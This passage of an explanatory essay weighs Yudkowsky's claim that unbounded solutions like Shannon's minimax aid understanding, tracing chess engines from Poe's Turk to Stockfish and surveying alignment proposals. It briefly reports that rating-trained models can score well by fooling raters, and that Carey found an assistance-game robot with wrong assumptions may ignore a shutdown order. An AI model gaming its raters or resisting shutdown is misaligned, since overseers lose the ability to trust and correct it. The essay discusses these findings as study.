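Yudkowsky's remedy is to identify what the bad solution left out and add it to the problem as a requirement. In this case, the agent must be able to approve a successor without knowing exactly what it will do. The theorist can then try, for example, an agent that searches all possible proofs for one showing that the successor is safe. This agent is still absurdly unrealistic, but the difficulty remains. Kurt Gödel proved that a consistent formal system that can express ordinary arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so an agent that reasons within such a system can't prove that a successor using the same system will reason reliably. Yudkowsky takes this obstacle as a sign that the new version of the problem is worth studying. He warns that a paper that was very easy to write has probably left out whatever was confusing.

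A theorist can also hide the confusing part in an undefined term. AIXI is supposed to be outside its environment, but a real computer is part of the world and could drop an anvil on its own head. Someone might try to fix this by adding a term for the expected value of every effect that an action has on the agent's own hardware and thinking. The formula would then seem complete, but nobody knows how to calculate the new term, so there is no longer a program to run, even on an unlimited computer.

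The code-writing test detects the undefined term immediately, as it did "move goodness". It doesn't detect the simulated successor, because any competent programmer could write the simulation if given the successor's code and an exact model of its surroundings. So failing the test is good evidence of confusion, but passing it is weaker evidence that someone understands the problem. A person still has to judge whether the program solves the original problem.

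### How accurate is the story?

Yudkowsky makes several mistakes about Poe and chess, most of which don't matter to his argument. The Arbital dialogue dates Poe's essay to 1833, and an early draft of the longer page had 1830. Blaine says the hidden player was a midget, but the known players were men of ordinary size. He also says Poe spent half of his essay arguing that no automaton could play chess, but Poe gives this argument only a few paragraphs and spends most of the essay on the Turk itself.

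Yudkowsky calls Poe "an amateur magician" on the Arbital pages and an accomplished one in the dialogue. He gives no source for either description, and Poe's essay is poor evidence for them, since Poe borrowed heavily from Brewster and got the Turk's mechanism wrong.

In 1997 Deep Blue beat Kasparov, the reigning world champion, in a six-game exhibition match. Yudkowsky is wrong to say that it won the world championship, which Kasparov kept until he lost it to Vladimir Kramnik in 2000. MIRI says only that the machine beat the human world champion, which is correct. The mistake doesn't affect the lesson, which depends on how well the machine played.

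The claim that Shannon wrote the first paper on computer chess is defensible if it means the first technical article devoted to programming a computer to play. But Babbage had published his thoughts on a chess automaton in 1864, and Norbert Wiener had sketched a chess-playing machine in his book *Cybernetics* in 1948. Blaine says that human understanding took an extra hundred years to get from Poe to Shannon. That is a poor measure of how hard it was to overcome Poe's confusion, because Babbage had covered a good part of the distance within thirty years, and hardly anyone worked on the problem after that.

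Yudkowsky also gives Poe too much credit in saying that Poe identified what makes chess computationally difficult, the combinatorial explosion, in which the number of possible games multiplies with every move. Poe says only that one move does not determine the next, and never mentions how many games are possible. His argument would also rule out a machine for noughts and crosses, which has very few combinations. The mathematicians Babbage consulted were the ones who worried about the number of combinations.

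Correcting this mistake strengthens Yudkowsky's example. Anyone who objects that chess has too many combinations to search has already thought of searching them, and is close to Shannon's unbounded solution, whereas Poe gives no sign of having considered such a search.

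## Whether a solution in principle helps

Shannon clearly understood chess better than Poe did. It is harder to say how much Shannon's account of perfect play helped the people who later built strong programs, or whether anything similar would help with alignment.

### From perfect play to Deep Blue

Perfect play may be a poor guide to playing well in limited time. Minimax rates every position only as a win, a draw or a loss. Shannon noted that to a perfect player, the smallest winning advantage is as good as mate in one, but a real player would much rather be a queen ahead than a pawn ahead. And if the starting position is a draw, minimax gives no reason to prefer a challenging opening move to a dull one, as long as both keep the draw.

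Shannon therefore spent most of his paper on a program that could run in practice. It would look a few moves ahead and apply an evaluation function, a formula that estimates how good an unfinished position is. His sample formula gave 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn. It took off half a point for each of several pawn weaknesses, added a tenth of a point for each legal move, and subtracted the opponent's total. The program would then apply minimax to these estimates as if they were the results of finished games.

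Minimax gives the right answer when the values at the ends of the branches are exact, but the theory of perfect play does not justify using it when those values are guesses. Around 1980 the computer scientist Dana Nau showed that in some games, a program that looks further ahead before guessing makes worse choices. In chess, looking further ahead usually helps a great deal, but programmers learned this from experience.

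Stopping at a fixed depth also causes blunders. If the last move the program examines is a queen capturing a queen, it scores itself a queen ahead, even though the opponent is about to recapture. Shannon proposed following captures and checks until the position was stable, and ignoring moves that looked pointless. Strong players do something similar. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot had asked a chess master to think aloud about a position, and the master considered only 44 positions before choosing. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Claude Shannon*, most programmers preferred this selective approach until the 1970s, when faster computers and better algorithms made it more effective to examine nearly everything.

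Alpha-beta pruning was the most important of those algorithms. In Shannon's worked example, White has three moves and Black has three replies to each. Black's best replies leave White with +1, −7 and −6, so White should play the first move. Plain minimax evaluates all nine positions to find this out. Alpha-beta can do it with five:

1. The program evaluates all three replies to the first move and finds that White is sure of at least +1.
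2. It turns to the second move, and the first reply it tries is worth −7. Black can hold White to −7 or less, so this move is worse than the first one whatever the other two replies are worth. The program skips them.
3. The first reply it tries to the third move is worth −6, so it skips the other two again.

The saving depends on the order in which the program tries moves. If it had tried the −7 reply last, it might have saved nothing on the second move. With ideal ordering and thirty legal moves in every position, a search of three moves by each side needs about 54,000 evaluations instead of 729 million. For a whole game, ideal ordering would still leave about 10^60 of the 10^120 lines in Shannon's estimate, which is too many to search for perfect play.

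Alpha-beta shows how an unbounded solution can help with a bounded one. Minimax defines what the program should calculate, so a programmer can prove that the replies alpha-beta skips could not change the answer. The idea was not obvious even to people who knew about minimax. In 1956 John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, recommended it to an IBM programmer who was writing a chess program, but failed to convince him.

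Deep Blue used a version of alpha-beta and could search up to 330 million positions a second, according to *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021). Its evaluation function combined about 8,000 features of a position. An earlier version had lost to Kasparov in 1996, and the builders said they spent the vast majority of their time between that match and the rematch on the evaluation function. The theory of perfect play helped them least with that part of the program.

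In endgames, programmers can use the perfect method itself. Deep Blue had a database of endings with five pieces and some with six, according to *Learning to Play* (2026). Such databases give exact minimax values and now cover all endings with up to seven pieces, including the kings. One position requires 549 moves to force mate if the players ignore the fifty-move rule, and no program plays it correctly without the database. In 2007 researchers used databases and search to prove that draughts is a draw with best play, but chess is still unsolved.

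### Programs that learned to judge positions

In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero replaced the hand-made evaluation function with a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of values set during training. *Latent Planning via Embedding Arithmetic* (2025) explains that AlphaZero started with only the rules and learned entirely by playing against itself.

Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program, learns in the same way, through a cycle described in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025). The network suggests moves and predicts who will win. A search explores the suggested moves, focusing on those that lead to favorable predictions, and plays the move it has visited most. Training then adjusts the network so that its suggestions match the search's visits and its predictions match the final results. The improved network guides the next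 round of games.

This kind of search averages its predictions instead of taking the highest and lowest values. But it concentrates on each side's best moves, so with enough visits the average approaches the minimax value. AlphaZero therefore kept the game tree and the idea that a position's value comes from how games end. It also needed a neural network and far more practice games than any person could play. Shannon had considered a program that adjusted its own evaluation function according to its results, but thought the available methods were not very practical.

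Stockfish is the strongest chess program in 2026. It beat Reckless to win its twelfth Top Chess Engine Championship in a row, according to Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) reports that in April Stockfish had an Elo rating of 3652 and Leela, another chess program, had 3444. Elo ratings measure strength from game results, and a player with a 200-point lead is expected to score about three points out of four.

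Stockfish still searches with alpha-beta, but version 16.1 removed the last of its hand-written evaluation, according to the release notes on Lichess. The Stockfish team trained version 19 on hundreds of billions of positions scored by a Leela network. The team says the previous version could search over 500 million positions a second on the best hardware. The leading program thus combines a search descended from Shannon's with a learned evaluation.

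Some networks play well without any explicit search. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained one to predict the value Stockfish would give each legal move. It plays the move with the highest prediction. In fast games against people on the website Lichess it reached a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level. Ruoss and colleagues also ran a tournament between programs, on a separate rating scale:

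| Program | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2418 | 2858 |
| Ruoss and colleagues' network | 2299 | none |
| Stockfish 16 | none | 2935 |

The network that plays without searching still depends heavily on search done in advance. Calculating its training data took the equivalent of 8,864 days on a single processor, nearly all of it spent on Stockfish looking ahead.

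I think the chess record supports only a modest version of Yudkowsky's claim.

Programmers used the definition of perfect play to prove that a shortcut was safe and to solve small endings exactly. They could not use it to judge ordinary middlegame positions, which they did first through years of manual work and later through training.

### A program nobody understands

A reader of Yudkowsky's dialogue on Solomonoff induction raised a different objection, suggesting that people with enough resources can train a neural network to do a task well enough without a theory of how to do it. The reader thought this might work for well-specified problems such as chess, but left open whether it would work for a friendly AI.

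Yudkowsky infers that people who can't state a program for a task don't understand it. It would be a much stronger claim that no such program exists, and a well-behaved program probably does. For conversations up to any fixed length, for instance, some enormous table lists a good reply to everything a user could type. Such a program is hard to find, but training finds programs that nobody could have written. Ruoss and colleagues trained a network of about 270 million numbers, which they can run and copy but could not have written down themselves.

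Yudkowsky's defenders can reply that training is itself a procedure somebody has to state. On an unlimited computer, it could simply try every network of a given size, score each one, and keep the best. All the difficulty is then in the scoring. The rules of chess determine who has won, so a programmer can easily write the scoring code. For alignment, the programmer would need code that scores how well an AI's behaviour serves people, which is very close to what Yudkowsky said nobody could write.

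But a network can sometimes learn a task without being scored on it. Ruoss and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, a language model that OpenAI had trained to predict text and then to follow instructions. It reached a rating of 1755 against other programs on Lichess and solved two thirds of the puzzles. It had presumably learned chess from written games by people who were trying to win. People also leave plenty of records of decent behavior, so a network might learn to behave decently from examples too, even if nobody can define decency.

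This is a serious reply, and how strong it is depends on how the network behaves in situations unlike its examples. The language model played much worse than programs whose training rewarded winning. For alignment, the worrying cases involve an AI that can do things its teachers can't, where there are few good examples to copy. Developers also train models on people's ratings of their answers. Unlike checkmate, which is determined by the rules of chess, a high rating depends on whether the answer looks good to the rater, so an answer that fools the rater can score as well as a good one.

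A trained network can fail to achieve a goal even when the goal is exact. Sandmann and colleagues examined which move Leela's network would choose at each stage of its calculation, without the usual search. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which the network found the winning move partway through and then chose a different one. Nearly half of these puzzles ended in checkmate. The network still represented the later moves of the winning line, but its last stages favoured safer play. When the researchers counteracted this tendency, the network solved 71.7 per cent of the puzzles it had got wrong.

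They also checked whether the training goal caused the mistake, and found that the goal would have put almost all its weight on the right move. They could tell because a chess puzzle has a known solution. Researchers have no equivalent solution for checking whether an AI has made a similar mistake about what people value.

### The best program for a given machine

The best program for a real computer might not resemble a cut-down version of the perfect one. Shannon wrote that a chess strategy should be matched to the computer's strengths and weaknesses. Torres's machine won its endgame with a short list of rules and no search. With the equipment available in 1912, that was a much better design than minimax, even if it took more moves than necessary.

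Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, turned this idea into a theory in the 1990s. He used the term "calculative rationality" for a program that would eventually reach the choice a perfect reasoner would have made at the start. Exhaustive minimax has this property but is useless for playing a game. In 1995 Russell and Devika Subramanian defined an alternative, bounded optimality. Take a machine *M*, a class of environments *E* and a measure of success *U*. For each program *p* that *M* can run, let *V*(*p*) be the expected value of *U* when *p* runs on *M* in those environments. The bounded-optimal program is the one with the highest *V*(*p*).

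This definition takes into account the time a program spends computing, because the world keeps changing while it runs. One example is a machine that sorts mail and has to read each address before the next letter arrives. A more accurate reading method can make the machine perform worse overall if it takes too long. A machine with a finite memory can hold only finitely many programs, so there is always a best one, even when perfect behaviour is impossible.

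Computational complexity, the study of how much computation problems require, gives another reason to doubt that unbounded solutions teach much. With unlimited computing power, anyone can factor a number by trying every smaller number as a divisor. That method is ancient, and knowing it helps only a little in finding the fast methods that mathematicians developed in the twentieth century. The same approach works whenever there are finitely many possible answers and a program can check each one. So someone can have an unbounded solution just by knowing what counts as a correct answer, with very little idea of how to find one efficiently.

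Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that computing perfect play in a version of chess on an *n*-by-*n* board takes time that grows exponentially with *n*. Their result doesn't rule out a shortcut to perfect play on the ordinary board, which has a fixed size, but it makes a simple, general one look unlikely.

These are good objections to the last step of Yudkowsky's argument. The factoring example suggests that people without an unbounded solution may only be missing a definition of success. But that makes his point about alignment easier to defend, because alignment seems to lack such a definition. Russell's theory needs one too, since which program is bounded-optimal depends on *U*. Given *U* and a precise description of the environments, an unlimited computer could find the bounded-optimal program by trying every program, so Russell's definition is also a form of unbounded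 analysis.

Yudkowsky also argues that more capable agents may come closer to the ideal. Early chess programs had odd habits that came from their particular algorithms, while modern ones mostly seem to a human observer to play good moves. That is true of Stockfish, but Leela's network still has some odd habits when it plays without search, including an excessive caution that an analysis of perfect agents would not have predicted.

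### Proposals for an unlimited computer

Yudkowsky claimed in about 2016 that nobody could write a nice AI even for an impossibly large computer. By then there had been at least one serious attempt to say what such an AI's goal should be. In 2012 Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, proposed defining an AI's goal as whatever a particular person would write down after thinking for as long as they liked in a simulated environment with enormous computing power. The AI would only have to reason about how this simulation would turn out, not run it. The proposal assumes that data about the person's brain could be used to identify the right simulation, and that the person would stay sane and reach good conclusions.

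In 2016 Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two colleagues proposed a game between a person and a robot. Both get the same reward, but only the person knows what earns it, so the robot has to learn from how the person behaves. For simple versions, a computer with unlimited power could calculate the best strategy. But the designers still have to tell the robot who the person is, what rewards are possible and how people's actions relate to what they want. Ryan Carey showed in 2018 that if the designers get assumptions like these wrong, the robot may ignore an order to shut down.

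June Ku went further in 2019 and published code for an ethical goal function. The function takes a complete model of the world, including human brains, and is meant to compute what the people in it value and what they would value on reflection. Ku assumed unlimited computing power and a perfect model, and the result also depends on a philosophical theory of how brain states get their meaning.

Vanessa Kosoy's 2022 proposal deals with a fault in AIXI, which treats itself as separate from the world. Her AI would look for the agents whose actions led to its existence, infer their goals and help them. The proposal relies on a mathematical test for which physical processes count as agents and what they want. If the test picks out the wrong processes, the AI will help those instead.

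These proposals make Yudkowsky's original claim too strong for 2026, at least if writing code for a goal is enough. Nobody has shown that any of them would produce a well-behaved AI. As with the simulated successor, someone can write the program and still assume away part of the problem, but a critic can now identify which assumption fails.

MIRI also produced results of this kind, such as logical induction, a method its researchers published in 2016 for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. The method is far too slow to use, but it was a step towards describing agents with limited time, because it drops the assumption that an agent immediately knows everything that follows from its beliefs.

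At the start of 2024, MIRI put policy and public communication ahead of technical research because its leaders had come to think alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. It parted ways with its agent foundations team the same year. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that companies grow AI systems through training without understanding what they have made, and they call for an international halt to the development of superintelligent AI. They still think AI developers are confused about the problem, but no longer expect unbounded analysis to clear up the confusion before someone builds a dangerous machine.
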